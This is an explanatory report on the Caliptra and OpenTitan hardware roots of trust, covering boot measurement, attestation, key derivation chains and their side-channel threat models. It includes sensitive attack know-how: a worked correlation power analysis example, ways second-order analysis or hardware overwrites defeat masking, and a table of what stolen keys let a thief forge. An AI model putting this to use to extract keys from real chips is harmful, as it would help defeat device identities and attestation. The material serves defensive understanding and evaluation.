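# Open, side-channel-hardened roots of trust in data-center chips: Caliptra and OpenTitan

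## Caliptra and OpenTitan, and how power measurements reveal keys

A root of trust is a small security core, separate from a computer's main processor cores, that the rest of the system must assume works correctly. It holds the secret keys that give a chip its identity, checks the first code the chip runs, and signs statements about that code for outsiders. Caliptra and OpenTitan are the two main root-of-trust designs with public source code. Chip makers build Caliptra into data-center processors as a block, while OpenTitan first reached customers as a separate chip on the circuit board. Both include defences against side channels, which leak information through a chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. The leaked information can be enough to reconstruct a key. Some proposals for enforcing rules on AI chips would depend on keys inside such a core, so the strength of these defences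 matters for more than ordinary server security.

### What a root of trust does

Secure boot checks that the code in a processor's flash memory is genuine before running it. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts with code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after fabrication. That code uses a public key, also fixed in the chip, to verify a signature over the next stage of firmware. If the signature is valid, that stage runs and checks the one after it. If not, the boot stops. On OpenTitan's first chip, the ROM code checks the first changeable stage against keys belonging to the company that created the silicon, and that stage then checks the chip owner's firmware.

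In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage's code (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes) and records it before that stage starts. This helps when someone loads an old firmware version with a known vulnerability. The old version still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone would let it run, but the recorded hash shows which version ran.

Attestation lets someone outside the machine check that record. The remote party sends a fresh random number, and the root of trust signs it together with its measurements, using a key that only this chip holds. The remote party then traces the chip's certificate back to the manufacturer, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with the versions it accepts. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an earlier answer. DICE, an industry scheme for deriving the signing keys, mixes a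 secret unique to the device with the firmware measurements, so modified firmware gets different keys.

All of this depends on the keys staying secret. Anyone who extracts an attestation key can use any machine to sign any measurement they choose, and the remote party will see a valid signature. Flaws in the ROM or the hardware design are also hard to repair because, as MacDonald and colleagues point out, they persist in every chip already deployed.

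Three other kinds of security hardware overlap with a root of trust. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a standardised secure processor that Windows 11 requires for tasks such as disk encryption, according to Shah (2024) in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*. It also accumulates boot measurements, but other code has to send it the first one, and that code needs a root of trust beneath it. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of the main processor that runs a customer's own programs. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, it is meant to keep even a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, out of the customer's data. A hardware security module guards the keys of a business or cloud service and performs cryptography with them on request. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025)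 shows that these modules traditionally came as plug-in cards or rack-mounted boxes, though Microsoft now puts a small one in each new server. The boundaries are loose, since a root-of-trust chip can run TPM software and a trusted execution environment normally relies on a root of trust to prove to customers that it is real.

### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022 at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data-center hardware designs. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presented it as a reusable block for processors, graphics chips and accelerators. CHIPS Alliance (2022), a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware, took in the project that December. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so any company may build it into a chip for free.

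Caliptra's founders deliberately kept its scope narrow. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the core block verifies its own firmware and provides identity and measurement services to the rest of the chip. The surrounding chip has to send Caliptra the measurements of everything else that boots, and Caliptra stores and signs them. The accuracy of a signed report about a processor therefore depends partly on the code that supplied the measurements. The specification also calls for chip makers to adopt the reference code unmodified. They are responsible for the layout, the foundry's components and any physical countermeasures, which are outside the specification's scope. Since power leakage depends on the physical circuit as well as the source code, two chips with identical Caliptra code can leak differently.

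CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides give the dates and contents of the first three releases below. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the fourth.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Corrections to 1.0; faster checking of elliptic-curve and hash-based signatures |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers; a wider subsystem with firmware recovery and a second microcontroller |
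| 2.1 | October 2025 | ML-KEM, the matching standard for key exchange; key management for encrypted storage drives |

Nearly a third of the design is post-quantum circuitry that did not exist in version 1.x. Kelly counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete subsystem, of which 521,368 belong to Adams Bridge, the hardware core for the two new standards. Version 2.2 is in preparation, and CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks on its USB boot interface and its verification for October 2026.

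These releases are source code, and chips follow much later. When the founders finalised version 1.0, Shah reported that the first chips containing it would appear in 2026. If version 2.1 takes as long, chips with its post-quantum core would arrive around the end of 2027, though companies that helped write the code could be faster.

It is difficult to establish which processors contain Caliptra today. Google Cloud's September 2024 description assigns it to CPUs, GPUs and Google's own AI accelerators (TPUs) but names no models. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), claims "broad adoption" but doesn't name any chips either. MacDonald and colleagues, four of whom did the work while at Google, wrote in November 2026 that open-source roots of trust now ship in production. They name Chromebooks for OpenTitan, but only data-center chips in general for Caliptra. AMD's server processors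 are an obvious candidate. *Microsoft Azure Security*, a set of unofficial notes, reports that Microsoft called Caliptra a commitment for AMD's server chips and its own, and adds that the first chips were only beginning to appear in 2026. AMD (2026) did not mention Caliptra when it introduced its EPYC 9006 server processors that July, which leaves open whether they contain it.

One company, Axiado, says that its control chip for servers integrates Caliptra and that it has demonstrated the chip on platforms with AMD's Genoa and Turin processors. Caliptra is in Axiado's chip there, not in the AMD processor. Kelly's slides mention deployment in all new Azure servers in 2025, but that line is about Microsoft's hardware security module. Chips with Caliptra have probably begun to ship, but none of these statements places it in a named data-center CPU or GPU.

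### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is older than Caliptra and has a clearer record. Google started it in 2018 with lowRISC, a not-for-profit company that came out of the University of Cambridge, and announced it in November 2019. heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025) names the storage maker Western Digital and the German security company Giesecke+Devrient as the other leading members. lowRISC stewards the project, and the public code is under the same Apache licence as Caliptra's.

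The first chip design, Earl Grey, is a discrete chip, meaning a complete microcontroller in its own package, and it can also serve as a full TPM. The project froze the design in June 2023 and sent it for fabrication that November, according to OpenTitan's timeline. The Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton began volume production in February 2025, and on 4 March 2026 Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale. Earl Grey can check its boot code with SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme built from hash functions. Google says it has begun a second-generation OpenTitan part, which is to add ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Caliptra already has both in source form.

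The Chromebook deployment is certain, but the planned deployment in Google's data centers is unconfirmed. In the March post, Google said it was working to bring the chip up there and expected to deploy it later in 2026. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, by Fraunhofer AISEC, the German research institute that tested the chip, describes it as "soon in Google data centers" near the beginning but as integrated into servers near the end. In late November 2026, lowRISC's *OpenTitan* page listed Nuvoton's chips as being in "several Google products and services", without specifying whether these included servers.

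OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling that, like Caliptra, is built into a larger chip. According to the project's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced the successful provisioning of a Darjeeling-based root of trust in October 2025. Provisioning means loading a chip with its secrets and certificates, so silicon existed by then. lowRISC says the root of trust is meant for Rivos's production server chips, which are not sold on the open market. This is good evidence that the hardware works, but weak evidence that servers containing it are in use. A third version, Peppermint, is designed for wearables and other small devices.

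Whether a root of trust is inside the processor or on a separate chip affects its exposure to physical attacks. CHIPS Alliance argues in the Caliptra specification that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a discrete chip's checks by inserting a device on the slow bus that connects the chip to flash memory. An integrated root of trust has no exposed wire between itself and the processor it measures. Data centers can use both. Google's architecture pairs Caliptra inside each processor with a Titan chip, Google's discrete root of trust, on the motherboard. Google lists OpenTitan as the open-source project behind its Titan chips.

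Google reports that engineers are adapting OpenTitan components for Caliptra, and lowRISC is helping to verify Caliptra 2.2. Shared components receive more scrutiny, but a flaw in one could affect both designs. Both designs are open, but lowRISC notes that a finished chip also needs memories, analog circuits and foundry components that are typically proprietary.

### From power traces to a key

A digital circuit represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing the bit means charging or discharging the wire, and the charge comes from the power supply. A wire that keeps its value draws very little current, so the current in a clock cycle rises with the number of bits that flip. Changing a register from 0000 to 1011 flips three bits, while changing it to 0001 flips one. An oscilloscope on the supply line can record the difference, mixed with noise from everything else the chip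 is doing, and a small coil near the package can pick up the magnetic field of the same currents. A recording of either signal during one cryptographic operation is called a trace.

Correlation power analysis, which Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier introduced in 2004, turns many traces into a key. Consider a toy device with a 4-bit secret key. It combines the key with a known 4-bit input by exclusive-or (XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ) and looks the result up in a fixed public table, here the one from the small cipher PRESENT. The attacker measures the power at the moment the table's output appears. For each of the sixteen possible keys, the attacker then works out what that output would have been and counts its ones. With four made-up measurements, the two best guesses look like this:

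| Input | Measured power | Ones predicted if the key is 5 | Ones predicted if the key is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 2 | 2 |

The predictions for key 5 correlate with the measurements at 0.999. Key 11, the closest competitor, reaches 0.71. The key is 5.

Real traces are far noisier, and the number an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation one-tenth as strong requires about a hundred times as many traces. The method is so effective because the attacker can recover the key one byte at a time. A 128-bit key for the AES cipher has 16 bytes, so testing each byte separately takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying whole keys would take up to 2^128.

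Masking disrupts the prediction step by splitting the secret value into random shares, so the chip never handles the value itself. If the value is 1011, the chip might draw the random mask 0110 and compute 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101. It then works with the shares 1101 and 0110, whose XOR is the original value. On the next run the mask might be 1100, which makes the other share 0111. Each share on its own is uniformly random, so the chip draws the same average power while handling it whatever the secret is, and a prediction based on the right key correlates no better with the measured power than one based on a wrong key.

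A two-share mask is a first-order protection, meaning that it defeats statistics on one measured point at a time but not on combinations of points. If a secret bit is 0, its two shares are 00 or 11; if it is 1, they are 01 or 10. Each share is 1 half the time in both cases, so neither reveals the bit alone. But an attacker can add the power at the moment of the first share to the power at the moment of the second. The total number of ones is 0 or 2 for a secret 0 and always 1 for a secret 1. The averages are the same but the spread differs, and with enough traces the spread reveals the bit. Noise makes such combinations harder to exploit. When the noise amplitude doubles, an attacker needs about four times as many traces against an unmasked design and about sixteen times as many against two shares.

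Hardware can also undo a mask by accident. If a register holds the share 1101 and the next clock cycle overwrites it with 0110, the bits that flip are 1011, which is the secret. The power used in that cycle then depends on the number of ones in the secret, so ordinary correlation analysis works again. Designers have to keep shares apart in time and in wiring, and check that the software that converts source code into a circuit has not recombined them. A chip can XOR two masked values share by share, but multiplying them requires products that mix shares, and each of those products needs fresh randomness to stay safe. Lattice schemes such as ML-DSA work with numbers modulo a prime, so their shares add up to the secret modulo that prime, and the chip must sometimes convert between this kind of sharing and XOR sharing.

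Shuffling is a countermeasure with lower overhead. When an algorithm performs the same step on many values, the chip processes them in a new random order on each run, so an attacker doesn't know which value it is processing at a given moment. With n equally likely positions, the correlation at any one moment falls by a factor of n, which raises the number of traces needed by a factor of up to n². An attacker who sums the power over all the positions can reduce that increase to a factor of roughly n. Because shuffling only weakens the leak, designers often combine it with masking.

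To find out whether such measures work, laboratories commonly run TVLA, short for test vector leakage assessment. The tester records one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, in random order, and compares the two at every point in time with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average power of a group at that point, s² is its variance and n is its number of traces. A t-value beyond 4.5 in either direction counts as a failure. At a single point, chance produces such a value about seven times in a million. A test on traces with 100,000 points would therefore exceed the threshold by chance fairly often, so careful testers repeat the measurement and check whether the t-value exceeds it again at the same point.

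A confirmed failure means that average power depends on the data, but not necessarily that anyone can recover a key, because the data behind the difference may be public, such as an input on its way into the chip. A pass applies only to one chip, one measurement setup and one choice of fixed input. The standard version of the test examines points one at a time, so it can miss the two-point combination that defeats a two-share mask. The result also depends on the number of traces, since a real leak's t-value grows with the square root of that number. A leak whose t-value averages 1.5 after 10,000 traces would probably pass, but the average reaches 4.5 after 90,000.

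## The keys in the block and how they are derived

At every cold boot (a start from power-off), Caliptra derives a chain of secrets, mixing something new into each one to produce the next. A key's place in this chain determines whether an attacker who steals it can impersonate the chip until its next firmware update or for as long as the chip exists.

### One cold boot, key by key

The chain starts with the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random 512-bit value that differs from chip to chip. The chip stores it encrypted in one-time-programmable fuses, which the factory sets permanently. The obfuscation key, which decrypts the UDS, is part of the chip's hardware. Each chip maker supplies its own obfuscation key when it integrates the block, so the key does not appear in the public source code. Someone who reads the fuses or handles the fuse data at the factory gets only ciphertext.

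This protection is weak if all chips of a model share one obfuscation key. CHIPS Alliance warns that any secret key embedded in a hardware design has low value and will be worth nothing within "a number of quarters". An attacker can get the key by taking apart a single chip, and the loss of that chip will go unnoticed. The specification's threat table lists the obfuscation key both as a class key and as unique to the die, so whether chips share a key probably depends on the chip maker.

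According to CHIPS Alliance's specification of the version 2.1 ROM, the surrounding chip first copies the fuse values into Caliptra's registers at boot. The ROM code starts a small AES engine, which decrypts the UDS into slot 0 of the key vault, Caliptra's internal key store. It also decrypts the field entropy, a secret that the chip's owner can add, into slot 1. The ROM code then wipes the obfuscation key and the encrypted values from the registers, and they stay unavailable until the next cold boot.

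The remaining steps use HMAC, a keyed hash. It takes a secret key and a message and returns up to 512 bits that look random to anyone without the key, and nobody can work backwards from the output to the key. In the formulas below, KDF is a standard key-derivation function built on HMAC. The words in quotation marks are fixed labels, which keep keys for different purposes apart. The first step is:

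IDevID secret = KDF(UDS, "idevid_cdi")

In DICE, a secret of this kind is called a compound device identifier, or CDI. Once the ROM code has the CDI, it erases the UDS from the vault. The ROM code derives one ECDSA key pair and one ML-DSA key pair from the IDevID secret and two more labels. These key pairs make up IDevID, the chip's permanent identity. At the factory, the ROM code puts the public keys into a certificate request, and the chip maker's certificate authority signs a certificate for them. Someone on the production line could try to substitute their own request, so version 2 authenticates each request with a secret key from the chip maker.

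The second identity, LDevID, brings in the field entropy. The owner can burn random data into two 16-byte fuse slots after the chip arrives:

LDevID secret = HMAC(HMAC(IDevID secret, "ldevid_cdi"), field entropy)

The nested form works around a hardware limit on using vault contents as a message. The calculation uses both slots whether or not the owner has filled them, so programming a slot and resetting the chip produces a new LDevID. The ROM code signs the LDevID certificates with the IDevID private keys, then erases those keys.

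No firmware has affected the keys up to this point. The ROM code now loads the firmware and checks its signatures. The firmware has two parts: the first mutable code (FMC), a stage that the chip maker can update, and the runtime firmware, which answers requests from the rest of the chip. The ROM code records what it has loaded in a measurement register called PCR0. Each new item goes in through a hash:

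new PCR0 = SHA-384(old PCR0 ‖ item)

The sign ‖ means that one value follows the other. PCR0 starts at zero. The ROM code then adds a block of settings (including whether debugging is open and the firmware's security version), the chip maker's firmware-signing keys, the owner's firmware-signing keys and the hash of the FMC. The result goes into the next secret:

FMC alias secret = KDF(LDevID secret, "alias_fmc_cdi", PCR0)

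The ROM code derives the FMC alias keys from this secret and signs certificates for them with LDevID. The certificates list the FMC's hash and the chip's security state. The ROM code erases the LDevID private keys and starts the FMC, which does the same for the next stage:

runtime alias secret = KDF(FMC alias secret, hash of the runtime firmware)

This last formula is slightly simplified, because a hash of the firmware's manifest goes in too.

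Suppose an attacker gets the chip to run a modified FMC, perhaps with a stolen signing key. Changing even one bit of the FMC changes its hash and PCR0, so HMAC returns an alias secret unrelated to the original. The ROM code also writes the new hash into the new certificate. To pass as the genuine version, the modified FMC would need the genuine alias secret. It could compute that from the LDevID secret, but the ROM code has already overwritten the LDevID secret with the new alias secret.

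The next stage has weaker protection because the FMC itself supplies the hash of the runtime firmware. An attacker who exploits a bug in a genuine FMC could supply the hash of any runtime firmware and get that firmware's keys, and the certificates would look correct.

At the bottom of the chain, the runtime firmware derives leaf keys for other parts of the chip, one of which signs the remote party's random number. The leaf keys also depend on the firmware's history. Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without a reboot, and a second register accumulates every version that has run since power-on. A chip that went from version A to B to C therefore has different leaf keys from one that went straight from A to C, although both now run C. This matters if B has a known flaw, because B could have tampered with measurements in memory while it ran, but it could not erase the record of its having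 run from the register.

Keys that change with every update would be useless for encrypting stored data, so the ROM code also builds what CHIPS Alliance calls a key ladder. It starts from the LDevID secret and applies a one-way function once for each step between the firmware's security version and the highest possible version. If the highest were 10, version 7 firmware would get its key after three steps and version 6 firmware after four. Version 7 can therefore apply the function once more to get version 6's key and read old data. Because the function can't be reversed, an attacker who reinstalls version 6 to exploit an old bug does not get version 7's key.

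### What the key vault prevents

The vault protects keys from bugs in Caliptra's own firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, the vault has 24 entries of 512 bits each, and the microcontroller has no path for reading or writing them. Firmware can only refer to an entry by number, for example when having the elliptic-curve core sign a hash with the key in entry 7. The core then copies the key from the vault over its own wires.

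Two further rules prevent firmware from extracting keys indirectly. First, each vault slot lists the cores and inputs that may use its key, and firmware cannot change this list once the key exists. For instance, a seed for ML-DSA keys cannot go into the AES core. Second, when the HMAC core uses a key from the vault, its result can only go into another slot, where firmware cannot read it. Otherwise, malicious firmware could repeat a derivation using the public label and read the next key.

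For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who controls all changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's. This attacker cannot copy a private key, but can make the runtime alias key sign false reports. The attacker loses this ability when the owner regains control and installs corrected firmware, whereas a copied key would keep working on any other machine. The attacker cannot sign with IDevID or LDevID, because the ROM code erased both private keys before any changeable code ran.

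Opening the debug port does not expose the keys either. The hardware clears the vault and replaces the chip's secrets with fixed debug values, so a debugging session does not use the real keys. But the vault does not protect against side channels. The cryptographic cores compute with the real keys during normal operation, and their power draw can leak information about those keys.

### Why there are two signatures

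CHIPS Alliance's main specification describes every certificate as carrying both an ECDSA P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 signature. The ROM specification puts the two signatures on parallel certificates, one per algorithm for each identity. Each algorithm has its own key pair at every level, and the private key signs the certificate for the level below.

A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem that ECDSA's security depends on, which would let its owner compute a chip's private key from the public key in the certificate. This matters more for a permanent identity than for most signatures, because IDevID and LDevID certificates expire on 31 December 9999 and nobody can give a finished chip a new factory identity once ECDSA is broken. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists the addition of ML-DSA-87 as "Quantum Resilient DICE". The US National Security Agency also prescribes this parameter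 set for national security systems.

ECDSA is still useful because much existing software can verify only ECDSA signatures, and it offers protection if someone finds a flaw in ML-DSA or in its much newer hardware. The post-quantum algorithm, ML-DSA-87, needs 4,627 bytes for a signature and 2,592 for a public key, compared with 96 bytes each for ECDSA.

Using both ECDSA and ML-DSA adds protection only if the remote party requires both signatures. An attacker who extracts the ECDSA key from a leaky core then still lacks the ML-DSA key. If the remote party accepts either signature, the attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm or extract the key from the leakier core. Requiring both signatures doesn't protect against theft of the UDS, because both key pairs are derived from it.

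### OpenTitan's key manager

OpenTitan has a hardware block called the key manager for the same job. Its scheme is compatible with Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a document from a Google project for embedded software that settles details the DICE standard leaves open. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives three main steps. KM is a one-way function, which the hardware implements with KMAC, a keyed hash from the SHA-3 family:

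CreatorRootKey = KM(root key, hardware revision secret ‖ ROM hash ‖ life-cycle state ‖ device identifier ‖ software binding)

OwnerIntermediateKey = KM(CreatorRootKey, creator seed ‖ software binding)

OwnerKey = KM(OwnerIntermediateKey, owner seed ‖ software binding)

The root key, a per-chip secret in one-time-programmable memory, is the counterpart of Caliptra's UDS. The hardware revision secret is a constant in the logic gates, the same in every chip of that revision. The two seeds are in flash memory. The chip maker writes the creator seed at the factory, and the owner seed is written when ownership changes. An attacker who can read only one of these three places cannot compute the owner's keys. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the same block adds each seed one step earlier than the other document does, but the principle is the same.

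The software binding ties a key to code, and OpenTitan's two parallel key chains use it differently. In the attestation chain, the binding is a hash, first of the chip's fixed configuration, then of the chip maker's changeable firmware, and then of the owner's firmware and settings. The keys in this chain change with every update, as Caliptra's alias keys do. In the sealing chain, the binding is a tag that stays the same across approved updates, so data encrypted under those keys remains readable. Caliptra's key ladder serves the same purpose. According to OpenTitan's *Security*, only a boot chain signed with the expected keys can unlock the stored secrets.

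The designs add the owner's secret at different points in key derivation. Caliptra mixes in field entropy before it measures any firmware, so an owner can register LDevID once and recognise the chip after every update. OpenTitan's attestation chain adds the owner seed after measuring the chip maker's firmware, so the owner's attestation identity changes whenever that firmware does. Because flash is rewritable, a new OpenTitan owner can get a new seed, whereas Caliptra's fuses allow two additions of field entropy over the life of the chip. The designs also differ in whom a remote party trusts by default. Caliptra's certificates lead back to the chip maker, and the owner's endorsement is optional. In OpenTitan, the chip maker vouches for the hardware, but the attestation chain leads back to the owner's own certificate system.

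OpenTitan's key manager moves through its stages in only one direction until the next power cycle, and software can never read its internal key. The key manager can derive working keys from the internal key and pass them directly to the AES core, the KMAC core or OTBN, the coprocessor for public-key cryptography. This process, called sideloading, puts the keys in registers that software cannot read, which gives them the same protection as a slot in Caliptra's vault. Software can also request a key for its own use, and it can read that key.

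OpenTitan's documentation is less clear about the seeds for the identity keys. *Identities and Root Keys* lists them as outputs to a software register, which the code must erase before a later stage starts. But it also includes in their derivation a constant intended for values that go straight to OTBN. If the seeds do pass through software, their secrecy depends on correct boot code as well as on hardware.

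OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for its newer key manager describes a slot-based design that can hold keys for several boot stages at once, each with a policy on what may be derived from it. One configuration adds a field-entropy stage before the creator seed and the owner seed, which brings it closer to Caliptra's order. The owner seed moves from flash to one-time-programmable memory, so the advantage of a rewritable seed would be lost. The block can also take a second, independent root key for a separate chain of identities. A key for a rule on AI chip use could then be kept separate from the chip's everyday identity.

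### What a thief gains from each secret

The earlier a Caliptra secret comes in the derivation chain, the more damage its theft does, because the thief can imitate whatever comes after it. To recover, the owner has to move the chip to keys that the thief cannot compute and stop trusting the old ones. If the thief has only a private key, the owner only has to change an input to that key, either the field entropy (for LDevID) or the firmware (for an alias key). The owner cannot change any input to IDevID. If the thief has the UDS, the owner has to add a new secret further down the chain, and field entropy is the only one available.

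| Stolen secret | What the thief could forge | How many devices | Can the owner recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation key | Nothing alone; with a chip's fuse contents, its UDS and field entropy | Every chip that shares the key, but the thief needs each one's fuse contents | No; only new silicon changes it |
| UDS | IDevID signatures, and so a false LDevID with any firmware below it | One | Partly: add field entropy and trust only the new LDevID |
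| Field entropy | Nothing alone; with the UDS, the genuine LDevID | One | Yes, if a slot is still empty |
| IDevID private keys | A false LDevID with any firmware below it | One | Partly: trust only the LDevID already on record |
| LDevID private keys | Certificates for any firmware and any debug state | One | Yes, if a slot is still empty |
| FMC alias private keys | Certificates for any runtime firmware under that FMC | One, with that FMC and those settings | Yes: install a new FMC and reject the old one |
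| Runtime alias private keys | Reports about the rest of the chip | One, with that runtime firmware | Yes: install new runtime firmware and reject the old one |

The rows for private keys apply to a thief who has both the ECDSA and ML-DSA keys, or just one if the remote party accepts it alone. The thief does not have the secret from which the keys are derived. A thief with only the LDevID private keys can sign false certificates, but one with the LDevID secret can compute the genuine alias keys for every firmware version the chip will ever run, so firmware updates no longer help.

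Recovery is also limited if the thief found the runtime alias key by measuring power use and still has the chip on a bench, because an update only forces the thief to measure again. The last two rows are more reassuring if the thief had only brief access and the chip is now back in a locked data center.

Almost every loss in the table affects one device. The largest possible loss is the signing key of the chip maker's certificate authority, which is outside the chip. Someone with that key could certify any number of invented IDevIDs, and nothing inside genuine chips would prevent it.

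### A UDS stolen before delivery

CHIPS Alliance designed field entropy to counter an attacker who obtains a chip's UDS before the chip reaches its buyer, for instance from someone at the factory who can use the obfuscation key. This theft is easier if the chip maker uses a production flow in which an outside machine generates the UDS seed and sends it to the fuses, because that machine could keep a copy. Caliptra 2 can instead have the ROM code take the seed from the chip's own random-number generator and write it to the fuses.

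The buyer installs the chip without noticing anything. The attacker can now compute the IDevID private keys on an ordinary computer, use them to sign an LDevID certificate for keys the attacker chose, and then sign alias certificates for any firmware. A remote party that trusts the chip maker's certificate would accept all of these certificates.

The owner can defend against this by programming field entropy when the chip arrives. After a reset, the chip has a new LDevID, which the attacker cannot compute because one of its inputs did not exist at the time of the theft. The owner records this LDevID and from then on accepts only certificates that chain back to it. The attacker can still produce valid IDevID signatures, but this owner no longer relies on them.

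Registration is the weak point because the owner has to be sure that the new LDevID comes from the chip in the rack, and the attacker can also produce the obvious evidence, IDevID's signature on an LDevID. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on that signature alone and to use a procedure that a remote attacker cannot intercept. One way would be to read the new public key over a direct cable in a controlled room. After registration, IDevID should not be used to sign a different LDevID unless the chip goes through the whole procedure again.

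The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot read the field entropy afterwards. It fails if a chip goes back into the supply chain with its entropy already programmed, such as for repair, and someone there copies all the fuses. A second-hand buyer may find both entropy slots already used. The chip still works, but its LDevID offers no protection from anyone who learned the fuse values earlier. There is also no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so owners have to keep their own list of valid ones. Programming field entropy is optional, and without it LDevID is no safer than IDevID.

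These measures protect an honest owner against outsiders. They would give less assurance to a regulator who did not trust the owner, because the owner controls both the entropy and the registration.

IDevID cannot be renewed in this way. Its keys depend only on the UDS and fixed labels, so the same chip derives the same keys at every cold boot. New keys would require a new certificate from the chip maker and a new UDS, but the fuses accept only one UDS. Version 2.1 of the ROM has a command that overwrites the UDS with ones when an owner retires a chip or hands it over. This destroys the secret in the chip without replacing it, and a thief who already has a copy can still use it. If the chip maker runs a revocation service, as CHIPS Alliance recommends, it can revoke the IDevID certificate. Remote parties that check the service would then reject the thief's signatures, along with any from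 the genuine chip that depend on IDevID.

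## What the side-channel protection is meant to withstand

A chip can only be hardened against a particular attacker, who could have anything from a cheap oscilloscope and an afternoon to a laboratory that can dissolve the chip's package and measure the bare silicon for months. The Caliptra and OpenTitan projects have both described the attacker they have in mind, and OpenTitan's is stronger.

### Caliptra: measurements from outside the package

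CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker has physical possession of the chip and unrestricted access to its pins, connectors and ports. The attacker can record current and voltage at the pins, pick up emissions at any frequency from radio to ultraviolet, trigger sensitive operations at will and measure how long they take, and heat or freeze the chip. Attacks that require removing the package lid or cutting into the silicon are out of scope.

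This limit excludes the cleanest measurements, because a tiny coil just above bare silicon can pick up the magnetic field of one small region, while a coil outside the package picks up the combined field of everything nearby. It is unclear how the exclusion applies to the many graphics processors that have no lid, where the cooler presses directly on the silicon.

The threat model in the Caliptra specification lists countermeasures against power and electromagnetic analysis only as a "strong recommendation". A later part of the specification makes them a requirement, saying that Caliptra "shall implement" countermeasures that deter side-channel analysis and glitching (disturbing a chip's power supply or clock to cause errors). Neither passage sets a measurable standard, such as the number of traces the chip must withstand, so it would be hard to show that a chip maker had fallen short.

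The specification is also inconsistent about how skilled the attacker is. Its threat table assigns side-channel attacks on the UDS and the identity keys to a "proficient" attacker, one grade below expert. Elsewhere, CHIPS Alliance argues that only "extremely resourceful attackers" matter, because Caliptra will occupy less than a square millimetre of a large chip and the rest of the chip will drown out its signals.

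The second argument has some merit, since an attacker facing ten times the noise amplitude would need about 10,000 times as many traces to defeat two-share masking. But the chip is quieter early in boot, when Caliptra is among the first parts to start and the chip's other boot code waits for Caliptra's ROM code to report that it is ready. Caliptra uses the UDS and the IDevID private keys only during this period. Every cold boot repeats the same derivation from the same inputs, so an attacker can average the noise away over many boots but lacks the varying inputs that correlation analysis needs. The leaf keys do provide varying inputs, because they sign a fresh random number on request, but they usually do so while the rest of the processor is busy and producing noise.

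The lid exclusion makes more sense given the attack CHIPS Alliance worries about most, in which someone in the supply chain, with unlimited time, copies a chip's secrets and sends the undamaged chip on to the buyer. An attacker who destroys the chip would have to get a counterfeit into the supply chain in its place, which is much harder. This reasoning is weaker if the attacker owns the chips and can destroy a few without anyone noticing.

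### OpenTitan: the highest Common Criteria level

lowRISC also assumes an attacker with physical access, but does not stop at the package. Its list of attacks includes laser fault injection, which needs a view of the silicon, and Fraunhofer AISEC exposed the die for its laboratory tests. lowRISC also names an external standard to meet. The target is AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five levels of vulnerability analysis in Common Criteria, an international scheme in which licensed laboratories evaluate products and government agencies certify them.

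A protection profile is a standard set of Common Criteria requirements for one type of product. lowRISC names two: PP-0084 covers separate tamper-resistant security chips, which fits Earl Grey, and PP-0117 covers secure subsystems inside larger chips, which fits Darjeeling. Both require AVA_VAN.5. Eurosmart (2026), the industry association behind PP-0084, announced an updated version in March. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the updated profile, not a chip, and its *Certification Report* (2026) confirms that the profile still requires AVA_VAN.5.

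No OpenTitan chip appears to have a public Common Criteria certificate yet. In September 2026, the simulation-tool company Antmicro (2026) announced joint work with Nuvoton and described Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip as "targeting" the 2014 version of PP-0084. Two months earlier, lowRISC (2026) mentioned "security certified" root-of-trust designs in the standard closing paragraph of a press release but named no certificate. On the project's own page, lowRISC describes OpenTitan only as "designed to meet" such requirements. Volume production began less than two years ago, so the lack of a certificate doesn't indicate that the chip failed an evaluation.

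The target is ambitious for its manufacturer, Nuvoton. *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59 configuration ver 1.1.5.5 Security Target Lite* (2026) claims AVA_VAN.4, one level lower, for Nuvoton's established line of TPM chips.

Antmicro mentions a second target, FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A FIPS certificate would be little evidence of side-channel protection. *Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025), a talk by a cryptographer at Tampere University, described FIPS testing as functional tests plus "checklist compliance", with leakage tests only slowly arriving at the higher levels. Nuvoton is aiming for level 1 overall and level 3 for physical security, the same levels as in NIST's *Certificate #5087*. That certificate covers a login-key module built on Google's Titan chip and lists non-invasive security, the category that includes side channels, as "N/A". It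 does not mention OpenTitan, but it shows that a security chip can pass FIPS 140-3 without a side-channel test.

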